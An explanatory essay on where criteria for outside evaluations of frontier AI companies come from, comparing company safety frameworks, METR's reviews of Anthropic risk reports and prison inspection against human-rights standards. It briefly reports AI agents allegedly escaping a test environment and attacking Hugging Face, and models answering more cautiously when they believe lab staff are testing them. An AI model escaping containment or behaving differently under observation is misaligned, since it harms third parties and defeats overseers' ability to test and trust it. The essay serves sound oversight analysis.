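# Criteria for External Evaluation of AI Systems and Where to Anchor Them

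## What evaluation criteria are and what makes them fit for use

An evaluation criterion is a stated requirement against which an evaluator judges what it finds. Food inspectors, financial auditors and prison inspectorates, the standing public bodies that visit prisons and report on what they see, all work from criteria. The organisation being judged, such as a prison service or a technology company, is the operator. An evaluator is external if it is not part of the operator, and is often called a third-party evaluator in writing about AI. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has only recently come under this kind of scrutiny. The companies that build it publish their own rules for managing severe risks, called safety frameworks, but outsiders have had few settled criteria of their own.

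Evaluation criteria became a pressing matter in autumn 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. Six technology firms then pledged in a White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* covers the accord. No standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, so evaluators stood to get access before anyone had agreed on the criteria they should use.

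### From norm to finding

A criterion comes between a norm and a finding. A norm is a general statement of how things ought to be, such as that prisoners should get the same health care as people outside. Nobody can inspect a prison against that statement as it stands, because two inspectors could look for quite different things. A criterion narrows it, for example to a requirement that a prisoner who asks for a nurse sees one within 24 hours (the example and its numbers are invented). The 24 hours is a threshold, the value at which the judgement changes. The inspector also needs an indicator, an observable sign that the prison probably meets the criterion, such as the share of requests over the past three months that led to an appointment in time. The evidence is the request slips, the appointment book and interviews with prisoners. The finding is whether the prison met the criterion or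 fell short of it, and by how much.

Something can be lost at every link. The appointment book may show a visit within 24 hours that lasted only two minutes. Prisoners who have given up asking leave no slips. Someone also had to choose the 24-hour limit, because the norm contains no number. If the prison governor disputes the finding, the inspector has to be able to show where each part of the chain came from. A criterion's anchor is the source of its content and authority.

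Accountants have carefully defined terms for the lower half of this chain. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for checking things other than past financial accounts, such as a company's environmental programmes or internal controls. The board defines criteria as the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate a subject. It divides the strength of evidence into sufficiency (quantity) and appropriateness (quality), and cautions that evidence is ordinarily persuasive rather than conclusive.

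Some AI evaluations already get too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release but got four, according to NPR. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for working conditions that lists 20 business days or more as the time an independent evaluation often needs. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the four days, and better criteria would not have given it more time.

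### Verifying a claim and evaluating against a standard

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, distinguishes verification from evaluation, which readers of evaluators' reports easily confuse. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation is broader and covers any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that operate them. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, the auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information for both.

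In verification, the operator sets the question by making a claim, whereas an evaluator who works from a standard takes the question from whoever wrote the standard. Both kinds of work were under way or on offer by late 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is a plan for verification, in which evaluators try to confirm or refute developers' claims about the danger of models covertly working against them. At OpenAI, the non-profit laboratory Transluce is to look for what is missing from the company's own alignment tests (tests of whether a model does as its developers intend), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's claims alone could not guide that search, because the gaps are by definition things about which the company has made no claim.

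Verification is harder to distinguish from evaluation when a company's claims are more ambitious. An auditor needs records to verify how much computing power the company used to train a model, but verifying that the model is safe to release requires a view of what "safe" means, which the company's claim does not supply. The auditor is then evaluating the model, even if the contract describes the work as verification.

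Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should evaluate a company against its own stated policies, the regulations that apply to it, and industry best practice. An auditor can therefore do a full evaluation and still have held the company only to rules that the company wrote. For this reason, it helps to name the kind of verdict as well as the activity. A compliance verdict is a finding on whether the operator kept the rules that bind it or that it set itself. An adequacy verdict is a finding on whether what the operator does is good enough by an external criterion.

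### A promise kept at 45%

A hypothetical case shows how much the two verdicts can differ. A company tests its models' cyber skills with its own set of 100 hacking tasks. In its safety framework, it promises extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of them. A new model solves 45%, so the company prepares to release it without the extra safeguards.

An external evaluator checks that the company ran the whole test as the framework describes and that the model did solve 45 tasks. If all of this is true, the company has kept its promise. It promised safeguards if the model reached 50%, and the model never did, so the company did not have to add them. It would be unfair to the company to report anything other than compliance.

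It is still unclear whether the model is safe to release. If the company drew its 100 tasks at random from a large pool of similar ones, a model able to solve exactly half of the pool would still score 45 or lower nearly one time in five. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model is below the line. The risk also depends on which 45 tasks the model solved. A set that includes every step of a break-in at a water company is more worrying than 45 textbook exercises. Finally, nothing in the case so far explains why the company set the line at 50% rather than 30% or 70%.

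Test results may also fail to hold outside the test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results carry over beyond a test's specific settings. Krywko reports one possible reason: researchers at Transluce found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are dealing with, and tend to answer employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but they are a particular concern when a company's own staff run its tests.

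None of this shows that the model is dangerous. A model that scores 45% might be harmless, and so might one that scores 55% but has good safeguards. To reach an adequacy verdict, the evaluator needs a criterion that does not come from the promise, for example that a person with no hacking skills cannot use the released model to break into the network of an ordinary small business. The evaluator would then have to say where the criterion came from.

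### Four anchors

It could come from any of four places.

| Anchor | Who writes it | Who can change it | What a breach means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own rules | The operator's managers or board | The operator alone, unless a law or contract ties its hands | A broken promise. Customers, staff and the public can hold it against the operator; a court can act only if some law also applies |
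| Human-rights standards | States, mostly through the United Nations and regional bodies, often with experts drafting | States, by agreement; courts and expert committees develop the meaning over time | For a state, a violation of a treaty or a departure from an agreed standard. For a company, usually a failure of responsibility with no direct penalty |
| Law | Legislatures, and regulators with powers from them | The legislature or regulator; courts settle the meaning | An unlawful act, for which a court or regulator can order a remedy or a penalty |
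| Technical and professional standards | Standards bodies and professional bodies, such as the IAASB | The same body, through its own procedure | Loss of the right to claim conformity, and sometimes professional discipline; legal effects where a law or contract adopts the standard |

The third column tends to get less attention than it deserves. Unlike a prison service, which cannot rewrite a human-rights treaty, the company in the cyber case could change 50% to 60% the week before a release. An evaluator with no other anchor would then have to use 60%.

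The fourth column is less tidy in practice, because a breach of one anchor can become a breach of another. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an incident in July, in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Because a company's policy is not a statute, the state sued under laws against public nuisance and against unfair or fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explained. The theory is that a company misleads people if it assures them of its safeguards and then ignores those safeguards. No court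 has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The choice of anchor also determines whose interests count. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) gives an example in its *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, which is for accountants who check companies' sustainability reports. A company that reports under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights has to focus on risks to the people its activities affect. Under some other reporting frameworks, a matter is relevant if it may create a financial risk for the company. Depending on the framework, an evaluator could examine almost entirely different events for the same company in the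 same year.

### Five properties of suitable criteria

A criterion can have a good anchor and still be unusable. ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner (the person who does the checking) to establish that the criteria are "suitable" before taking a job. The IAASB lists five properties of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The board wrote them with company reports in mind, but they apply to prisons and AI models with little adjustment.

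Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. The XRB describes a reporting framework under which a company must state how many hours its employees spent in training, with detailed instructions on who counts as an employee and what counts as training, so two accountants would arrive at the same number. But the hours of staff training at an AI company are almost useless to a hospital deciding whether to let that company's AI system into its network, so they are not a relevant criterion for that decision.

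Completeness means that the criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that AI companies cover in their policies with the risks in recent legal texts. The company policies fully covered information security but only partly covered harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The California and New York statutes omitted those harms altogether. Criteria from these sources might serve a bank well, but a school using them to choose a chatbot for its pupils would miss the information it needs most.

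Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The XRB gives the example of a requirement that a company describe its "principal risks". Without a method for identifying or assessing those risks, the requirement needs more work before anyone can use it as a criterion. "The company maintains robust safeguards" is also too vague. One evaluator would pass any company that filters its model's answers, while another would require the filter to withstand a month of attacks.

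Neutral criteria are free from bias. In the cyber case, the 50% threshold would not be neutral if the company had seen its score of 45% before writing the threshold into its framework. The test would be the same and the calculations correct, but the company would have fitted the criterion to the result. The XRB warns of considerable opportunity for management bias when a framework lets the company pick its own topics, and letting it pick its own threshold is no safer. The IAASB tells practitioners to consider who selected the criteria, and views an engagement more favourably when the intended users helped select them.

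A criterion would fail on understandability if, for example, a company required its models to stay below "Cyber Level 3" but defined Level 3 by a formula that only its own engineers could interpret. A buyer or a member of parliament could read the finding "below Level 3" and learn nothing from it. Publishing the formula would not solve this, because hardly anyone would understand it. The IAASB treats the availability of criteria to users as a separate condition from understandability.

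The IAASB leaves the weight of each property in a given job to professional judgement. The properties can conflict. For example, inspectors can count the telephones on a prison wing very reliably, but whether officers treat prisoners with respect is far more relevant, and two inspectors may well disagree about that. The IAASB uses the term "established criteria" for those set in law and those issued by recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process. Practitioners may presume these are suitable unless there are signs to the contrary, though criteria from expert bodies must also be relevant to what the users need to know. A company's own safety framework gets no such presumption, so an evaluator who wants to use it has to test it against all five properties.

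A practitioner who finds the criteria unsuitable and cannot get them changed must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the practitioner may not claim to have followed the standard. A practitioner who discovers the problem during the engagement must either withdraw or give a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or no conclusion. If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the practitioner can report on that part and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. In the cyber case, an evaluator could confirm that the company kept its promise and state in the same paragraph that nobody has assessed whether the model is safe to release.

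None of the IAASB's five properties directly concerns how strict a criterion is. A threshold of 90% on the company's test could be just as neutral, reliable and easy to understand as one of 50%, even though a model could do much more damage before reaching it. An evaluator who thinks the threshold is too lenient has to base that argument on the anchor.

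## Judging a company by its own rules

The most readily available standard for evaluating an AI company is its own safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "compliance review" to mean an outside check of whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so the review can be only as demanding as the framework itself.

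### Turning a framework into a checklist

A framework is usually a long policy document that mixes promises with background, hopes and explanations. The evaluator first has to pick out the promises, and the verbs are the best guide. In Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026), "we will publish" introduces a commitment, while "we aspire to" and "we expect to" do not. Anthropic also says that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan of safety improvements, are not hard commitments. It can miss one of those goals without breaking the policy, as long as it reports the miss.

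The evaluator then sorts the commitments. A commitment is checkable if two evaluators with the same records would almost certainly reach the same answer. The evaluator asks the company for those records and marks each commitment as kept, broken or undeterminable. Homewood and colleagues accept "undeterminable" as a proper finding when there is too little information. A fourth mark, "not yet triggered", would be useful for conditional promises whose condition has not arisen. Without it, these promises tend to be counted as kept, which makes the company's record look better than it is.

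The table applies this to five commitments from version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic issued in July 2026.

| Commitment | Checkable? | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Yes | Publication dates |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Yes | Access list and logs for the file |
| Commission a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year | Partly: nobody can name the day on which it becomes late | Contract, dates and the reviewer's report |
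| Aim to minimise redactions in the public report | No: the policy contains no measure of "minimal" | Both versions of the report |
| When in the lead, delay as needed until risk is contained or the lead is no longer significant | No | Assessments of competitors, records of the decision |

The first row takes a few minutes to check. A Risk Report is Anthropic's account of the dangers its models pose and how it controls them. Anthropic released the first with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company published another on 14 August. That was ten days before the six-month deadline, so Anthropic kept the commitment.

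A related clause is just as easy to check, but the result can depend on which version is applied. Under version 3.4, a report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered the period to 15 July, exactly 30 days before it was published. Anthropic had introduced this allowance on 8 July, five weeks before publication. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover every model publicly available when it was published, so a model released in those last 30 days would have counted as missing. The company logged the change and explained that it wanted thorough reports without last-minute additions, which is reasonable enough, but an evaluator still has to state which version they applied.

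The last row is much harder. The promise applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses its threshold for speeding up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead.

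Suppose that Anthropic has such a model, that its closest competitor is four months behind, and that Anthropic goes ahead without the strong argument. The evaluator asks for the file and finds a memo in which managers conclude that four months is not a significant lead. The policy doesn't specify how many months would be significant. Because the exception to the promise depends on what Anthropic believes, the memo is nearly all the evidence there could be. The evaluator can check whether the managers wrote it before the decision and whether they had looked at any data on competitors, but records compliance with the commitment itself as undeterminable. Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty in the policy, where it says it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies.

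Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. They cite a line in Anthropic's 2025 framework that the company "may" ask outside experts for input before final decisions, and suggest specifying what would trigger a consultation. For the clause about the lead, Anthropic could state in advance how it measures a lead and how many months count as significant.

### Design choices in a compliance review

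Of the three methods that Homewood and colleagues compare, the one that requires the fewest resources is grading each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Readers can match every grade to a sentence in the framework, but the grade for a vague sentence depends heavily on how the reviewer interprets it.

The second method adds a control framework between the company's objective and the reviewer's assessment. A control is a policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk. If the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might include two named staff who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls. This is far more reliable than grading the objective directly, but the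 company, or a firm it hires, chooses the controls, and all three of these could be in place while the safety case was badly out of date.

The third method grades processes by maturity on a five-level scale, from improvised to optimised, and often sets the third level as the target. The paper concludes that this is probably more than a compliance review needs.

The choice of evidence matters at least as much. The paper sorts sources into structural (such as organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as staff interviews and message threads) and technical (such as system logs and the reviewer's own tests). The episode in The Next Web's headline shows why the choice matters. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It disclosed in the August Risk Report that these had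 not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A reviewer would have had little chance of finding that gap in board minutes and organisation charts, but could have found it in system logs. Version 3.0 of the policy allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, so to judge whether the gap broke the policy, a reviewer would have to find out whether the contractors qualified.

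The remaining choices are who conducts the review, when, what the company discloses and what it does about bad results. In the paper's minimalist package, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads structural documents when the company chooses. The company then announces that a review took place and doesn't delay any releases. The comprehensive package adds specialists in AI and security, uses all four kinds of evidence and repeats the review every year. The company also publishes a summary and delays certain releases until it complies in key areas. Either package would let a company state truthfully that a third party had reviewed its compliance. Even a thorough review can go wrong, because reviewers want to keep their clients and employees may hold back what they know.

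### Confirming, challenging and helping out

Companies ask outsiders for more than compliance reviews. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, set out three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor works within the developer's framework and checks whether the developer tested properly and drew sound conclusions. The assessor can rerun the tests, examine whether they measure what they should, or trace the whole argument from the results to the release decision, which the Forum calls a holistic review. Rerunning tests is most useful when a result is surprising or close to a threshold, such as the 45% in the earlier cyber case. A holistic review can expose a weak inference, but the Forum cautions that documents describe how a company intends its safeguards to work, and the safeguards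 may perform differently under stress.

In robustness work, the outsider uses their own methods instead of the company's. In the cyber case, they would set new hacking tasks or try to break through the safeguards rather than rerun the original 100 tasks. In supplementation, the outsider lends expertise or staff to the company's internal assessment, so such help does not mean that anyone has judged the company's claims.

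Confirmation is the function closest to using the company's rules as criteria, and it has the same limits. In the cyber case, for example, an evaluator who only confirms would not question the 50% threshold.

### What METR judged in Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has published several outside reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), came out in October 2025 and dealt with whether models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. It found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

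The May 2026 review is the most instructive about criteria. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic explained its evidence for each major claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR rated each problem as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for problems likely to affect the report's key conclusion.

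These headings largely match the topics that Anthropic's policy lists for external reviews, but they leave the standard of proof to the reviewer, and METR set its own. METR was judging an argument rather than checking whether Anthropic had followed its policy.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers would fit a probability of 2% or 45%, which METR rated a significant issue. METR also criticised the survey's wording. Staff read at the start that their answers would help to rule a danger threshold in or out, and one table covered capabilities that "we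 don't expect to see".

Five employees at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, but dropped this point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

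Another objection was to the threshold itself. Anthropic had argued that risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress might still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Someone who checked only whether the model had reached Anthropic's threshold would have had no reason to raise this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. A simple pass or fail could not have shown that METR accepted the conclusion but found the case for it inadequate.

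METR also did not or could not check a good deal. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. It did not look deeply into Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons. It also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some evidence private. Anthropic made no redactions to the review, but it had the power to veto publication. METR disclosed that power and hopes it will be narrowed to redacting sensitive details.

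Reviews of this kind depend heavily on the company's consent. Anthropic's policy requires one only if a model crosses the threshold for accelerating AI research and redactions have removed important information from the public report. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of those bodies, has also been able to request a review. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

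### Why use the company's rules at all

Even so, evaluators have good reasons to begin with the company's own framework. The company has publicly accepted it, so it cannot easily complain that an outsider imposed the standard. People inside the company have also already had much of the argument that usually precedes an evaluation, about whether a requirement is fair or even possible.

A company's own framework also fits how the company is organised. Anthropic's policy names a Responsible Scaling Officer who carries it out, so the evaluator knows whom to interview and whose decisions to trace. The reports and approvals the policy requires should already exist, which makes evidence easier to collect than for a criterion new to the company.

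The most useful feature of judging a company by its own rules is that it can't easily deny breaking a precise one. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls from the first year of its framework. Its most recent evaluations at the time had finished three days after the end of a three-month interval, and some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right, but it could not claim to have met the three-month deadline.

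Some evidence suggests that such promises also change behaviour. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, although this is the company's own account. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit.

### When the company moves the bar

The main objection is that a company can change the rules it is judged by, as the same three-day breach shows. Anthropic responded to the breach by extending the evaluation interval from three months to six. It said that rushed evaluations were worse, which is plausible. But an evaluator applying the new text a year later would not have counted a delay of three days, or even two months, as a breach.

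Precise promises also make it easier to find a company in breach. Evaluators can't find that a company tested three days late if it promised only to test "regularly." If readers count only broken promises, the company with the weakest wording will look best, and lawyers will advise other companies to use similar wording. Comparing two companies' compliance verdicts therefore doesn't show which company is safer.

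The change in February 2026 was much larger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Since the first version, the commitment had included a pledge to pause if the company could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0 dropped this general pledge, and Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, chiefly when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures.

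Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on the same day. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the protections planned for later models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the strongest level of security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) was not currently achievable.

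These reasons rest on an argument about competition that Anthropic makes in the policy's introduction. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be less safe as a result. An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment. Some concluded that safety promises from AI laboratories are worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot.

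Anthropic's argument and the critics' complaint are compatible. A unilateral pause might make the world less safe, in which case the old pledge was a mistake and the new policy is better. Even so, people relied on the pledge, and the company withdrew it before it became hard to keep. In Anthropic's favour, the post explains that the company could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but declined because this would have undermined the policy's intent. An evaluator can report an open retreat more easily than a hidden one.

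The effect on verdicts matters more to the choice of anchor than the motive does. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, lacks safeguards that bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and releases it because a careless competitor is a month behind. Under version 2.2, the evaluator would have to record a broken commitment. Under version 3.0, the same release, with the same danger to the public, could count as compliant if the company published its analysis and obtained the approvals it requires of itself.

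### Conditions for relying on a company's rules

An evaluator can limit this problem by settling in advance which text applies. The agreement for the review should name the version and date of the framework, and the evaluator should judge each action by the version in force when the company took it. If a later version would change the result, the report should give both results. The evaluator should also get important interpretations of the framework in writing before seeing any results. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means.

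Notice of changes matters most shortly before a release. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its rules "prior to or on its effective date", which allows it to give no notice. A fixed notice period of, say, 60 days would give outsiders time to object and make it harder to raise a threshold for a model that was about to cross it. A company could still make an urgent change, as long as it kept reporting against the old version until the period ended.

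Finally, the company should keep a record of the commitments it has removed. Anthropic's page of versions offers a redline, a copy with every change marked, for several of its smaller revisions, but none for version 3.0, the largest. The changelog calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and links to the post, which explains the reasoning but doesn't list the deleted commitments one by one. A useful record would give the old wording of each deleted promise, the reason for deleting it, and whether any model then in development would have breached it. An evaluator could then keep testing the company against a promise it had withdrawn and report the result next to the official one.

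## Taking criteria from human-rights standards

HM Inspectorate of Prisons, which inspects prisons in England and Wales, takes its criteria from international human-rights standards and publishes them as its *Expectations*. Because the inspectorate writes the criteria itself, a prison governor who receives a bad report cannot change them before the next visit. The inspectorate does not treat the prison service's rules and targets, or the contracts of the companies that run some prisons, as binding on it, so a private prison could meet every target in its contract and still get the lowest grade.

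### How the Expectations work

Inspectors judge a prison by four broad tests, which HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Our Expectations* calls the tests of a healthy prison. They check whether the prison holds people safely, treats them with respect for their human dignity, gives them activity that is likely to benefit them, and prepares them for release. Each test has numbered expectations, which are the actual criteria, and each expectation has a list of indicators.

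Expectation 27 in the men's prisons edition of HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Expectations* (2023) is that prisoners live in a clean and decent environment in a good state of repair. Its indicators include a bed, chair, table and lockable cupboard for each prisoner, a lid and a screen for every toilet in a cell, and adequate space in each cell for the number of people who share it. Every list of indicators begins with a note that they describe evidence that may show the prison meets the expectation, but do not exclude other ways of meeting it. A prison without lockable cupboards can therefore try to show that it keeps belongings safe by other means.

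Few indicators have a numerical threshold, though staff should answer an emergency cell bell within five minutes, and a segregated prisoner (one kept apart from the others) should get at least an hour of outdoor exercise every day. For most of the rest, such as whether staff and prisoners are courteous to each other, inspectors must use their judgement.

Inspectors then grade the prison on each test as good, reasonably good, not sufficiently good or poor. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Inspection of HMP Bedford* (2024), a simplified summary of the full report, gives the grades as marks out of four. "Reasonably good" means inspectors found bad outcomes in only a few areas. "Not sufficiently good" means they found them in many areas, or in the areas that matter most to prisoners' well-being. No formula converts the expectations into a grade, so inspectors can give a serious failure in suicide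 prevention more weight than several failures in the laundry.

In the Expert Network on External Prison Oversight and Human Rights' *Adapting Standards of Best Practice to Local Contexts through Prison Oversight* (2024), the chief inspector of prisons, Charlie Taylor, explained that most inspections are unannounced and that most prisons get one every two or three years. He cannot order anyone to act, but if a prison alarms him, he can send the justice secretary an Urgent Notification, and the minister then has 28 days to reply publicly.

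### From the Mandela Rules to a finding

The Nelson Mandela Rules are the United Nations' minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, which date from 1955 and were revised in 2015. Rule 45 permits solitary confinement only in exceptional cases, as a last resort, for as short a time as possible, and with authorisation and independent review. The revision also prohibited solitary confinement for prisoners with mental or physical disabilities if it would worsen their condition.

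Expectation 13 puts much of this into the inspectorate's criteria. Prisons may segregate people only with proper authority and for the shortest possible time. One indicator is that they do not segregate prisoners who have a severe mental illness or are at risk of suicide, except in clearly documented exceptional circumstances and on the governor's authority. An inspector can check this in an afternoon by listing who is in the segregation unit, asking health staff which of them have a severe mental illness, and looking for the governor's written reasons.

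Inspectors visited Bedford, a small Victorian prison north of London, in autumn 2023. In *HMP Bedford*, HM Inspectorate of Prisons' summary of the visit, Taylor reported that the underground segregation unit held acutely mentally unwell men and called it "a disgrace". Sewage ran through the unit on days of heavy rain, and staff used sandbags and wellington boots, according to the Urgent Notification that the Inspectorate issued within a week of the visit. Segregation counts towards the safety test, on which inspectors graded Bedford poor.

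Expectation 13 is broader than Rule 45 in two respects. It covers every kind of segregation, whereas the Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. It also protects prisoners at risk of suicide, whom Rule 45 does not name. Inspectors could therefore fault the Bedford unit without proving that anyone there was in solitary confinement as the UN defines it. In another respect the criterion is looser, because the governor can document an exception, while the rule allows none for a prisoner whose illness would get worse. A prison that properly documented its exceptions could therefore satisfy the indicator and still break the rule.

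Some editions make such comparisons easy. *Expectations* (2026), HM Inspectorate of Prisons' criteria for the armed forces' detention centre, lists the treaty articles and rules behind each group of expectations. For the use of force and segregation, the list includes Mandela Rules 43 to 49 and several of the European Prison Rules, the Council of Europe's counterpart. A commander who considers a criterion unfair can look up its source and see how far the inspectorate has moved from the original wording.

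### Overcrowding at Bedford

The prison service calculates two capacities for each prison. One is the number of people it can hold without crowding. The other, which is often higher, is the number it can hold with crowding that the service still considers safe. The service's own rules can therefore allow two men in a cell built for one.

The Mandela Rules start from the opposite assumption. Under Rule 12, a prisoner who sleeps in an individual cell has it to himself at night. The rule allows exceptions for special reasons such as temporary overcrowding, but describes putting two people in such a cell as undesirable. Expectation 27 is slightly less strict, since it accepts shared cells with adequate space.

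In 2023, almost three-quarters of prisoners at Bedford lived in cells holding more people than they were designed for. Taylor wrote in the Expert Network on External Prison Oversight and Human Rights' newsletter that such arrangements "simply do not meet our expectations", and that it was important to keep reminding the prison service of this. Yet after a visit in summer 2026, HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Bedford* reported that most men still shared cramped cells designed for one, with rudimentary screening around the lavatory. The Prison Reform Trust, a charity, found that 72% of prisons were overcrowded, up from 63% in 2023–24, according to The Justice Gap's *72% of prisons overcrowded with ‘runaway sentence inflation’ behind overburdened jails* (2026).

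An evaluator who used the service's higher capacity as the criterion would have had nothing to report about any of this, as long as Bedford stayed below that capacity.

But a reader could not have learned from the grades alone that the overcrowding had not ended; that was only in the text of the report. Between the two visits, Bedford's grade for respect, the test that covers living conditions, rose from poor to not sufficiently good, although most men were still sharing cells. Health care, which counts towards the same grade, had improved considerably.

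Expectation 27 also has a weakness. Its indicator on space refers to "agreed minimum standards" for size, heating and ventilation, with no figures and no indication of who agreed them. If an inspector took these to be the standards the prison service uses to certify its own cells, the operator would again be setting the threshold. Taylor clearly does not read the indicator that way, but a successor could.

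### Why an inspectorate can ask for more than a court

The inspectorate's work is based on domestic law, the Prison Act 1952, and on a treaty, the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture. States that join the Optional Protocol must have one or more independent bodies, called national preventive mechanisms, that regularly visit places of detention. They must give these bodies access to the buildings and records and let them speak privately with detainees. The UK's mechanism consists of 21 organisations, including HM Inspectorate of Prisons. The Optional Protocol directs these bodies to take UN norms into account in their recommendations, but it contains no rule on the size of a cell or the length of a stay in segregation, so the criteria have to come from elsewhere.

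The visits are meant to prevent ill-treatment, so their criteria can be stricter than a court's. A court decides whether a state has already violated someone's rights. Naylor (2016) explains in *Human Rights and Their Application in Prisons* that the European Court of Human Rights finds inhuman or degrading treatment only if the suffering reaches a minimum level of severity and exceeds what is inevitable in legitimate punishment. In a Scottish case she describes, a court found degrading treatment where a prisoner had shared a cramped, gloomy cell for at least 20 hours a day, on average, with no access to a toilet at night. To prevent ill-treatment, inspectors have to criticise conditions before they become that bad.

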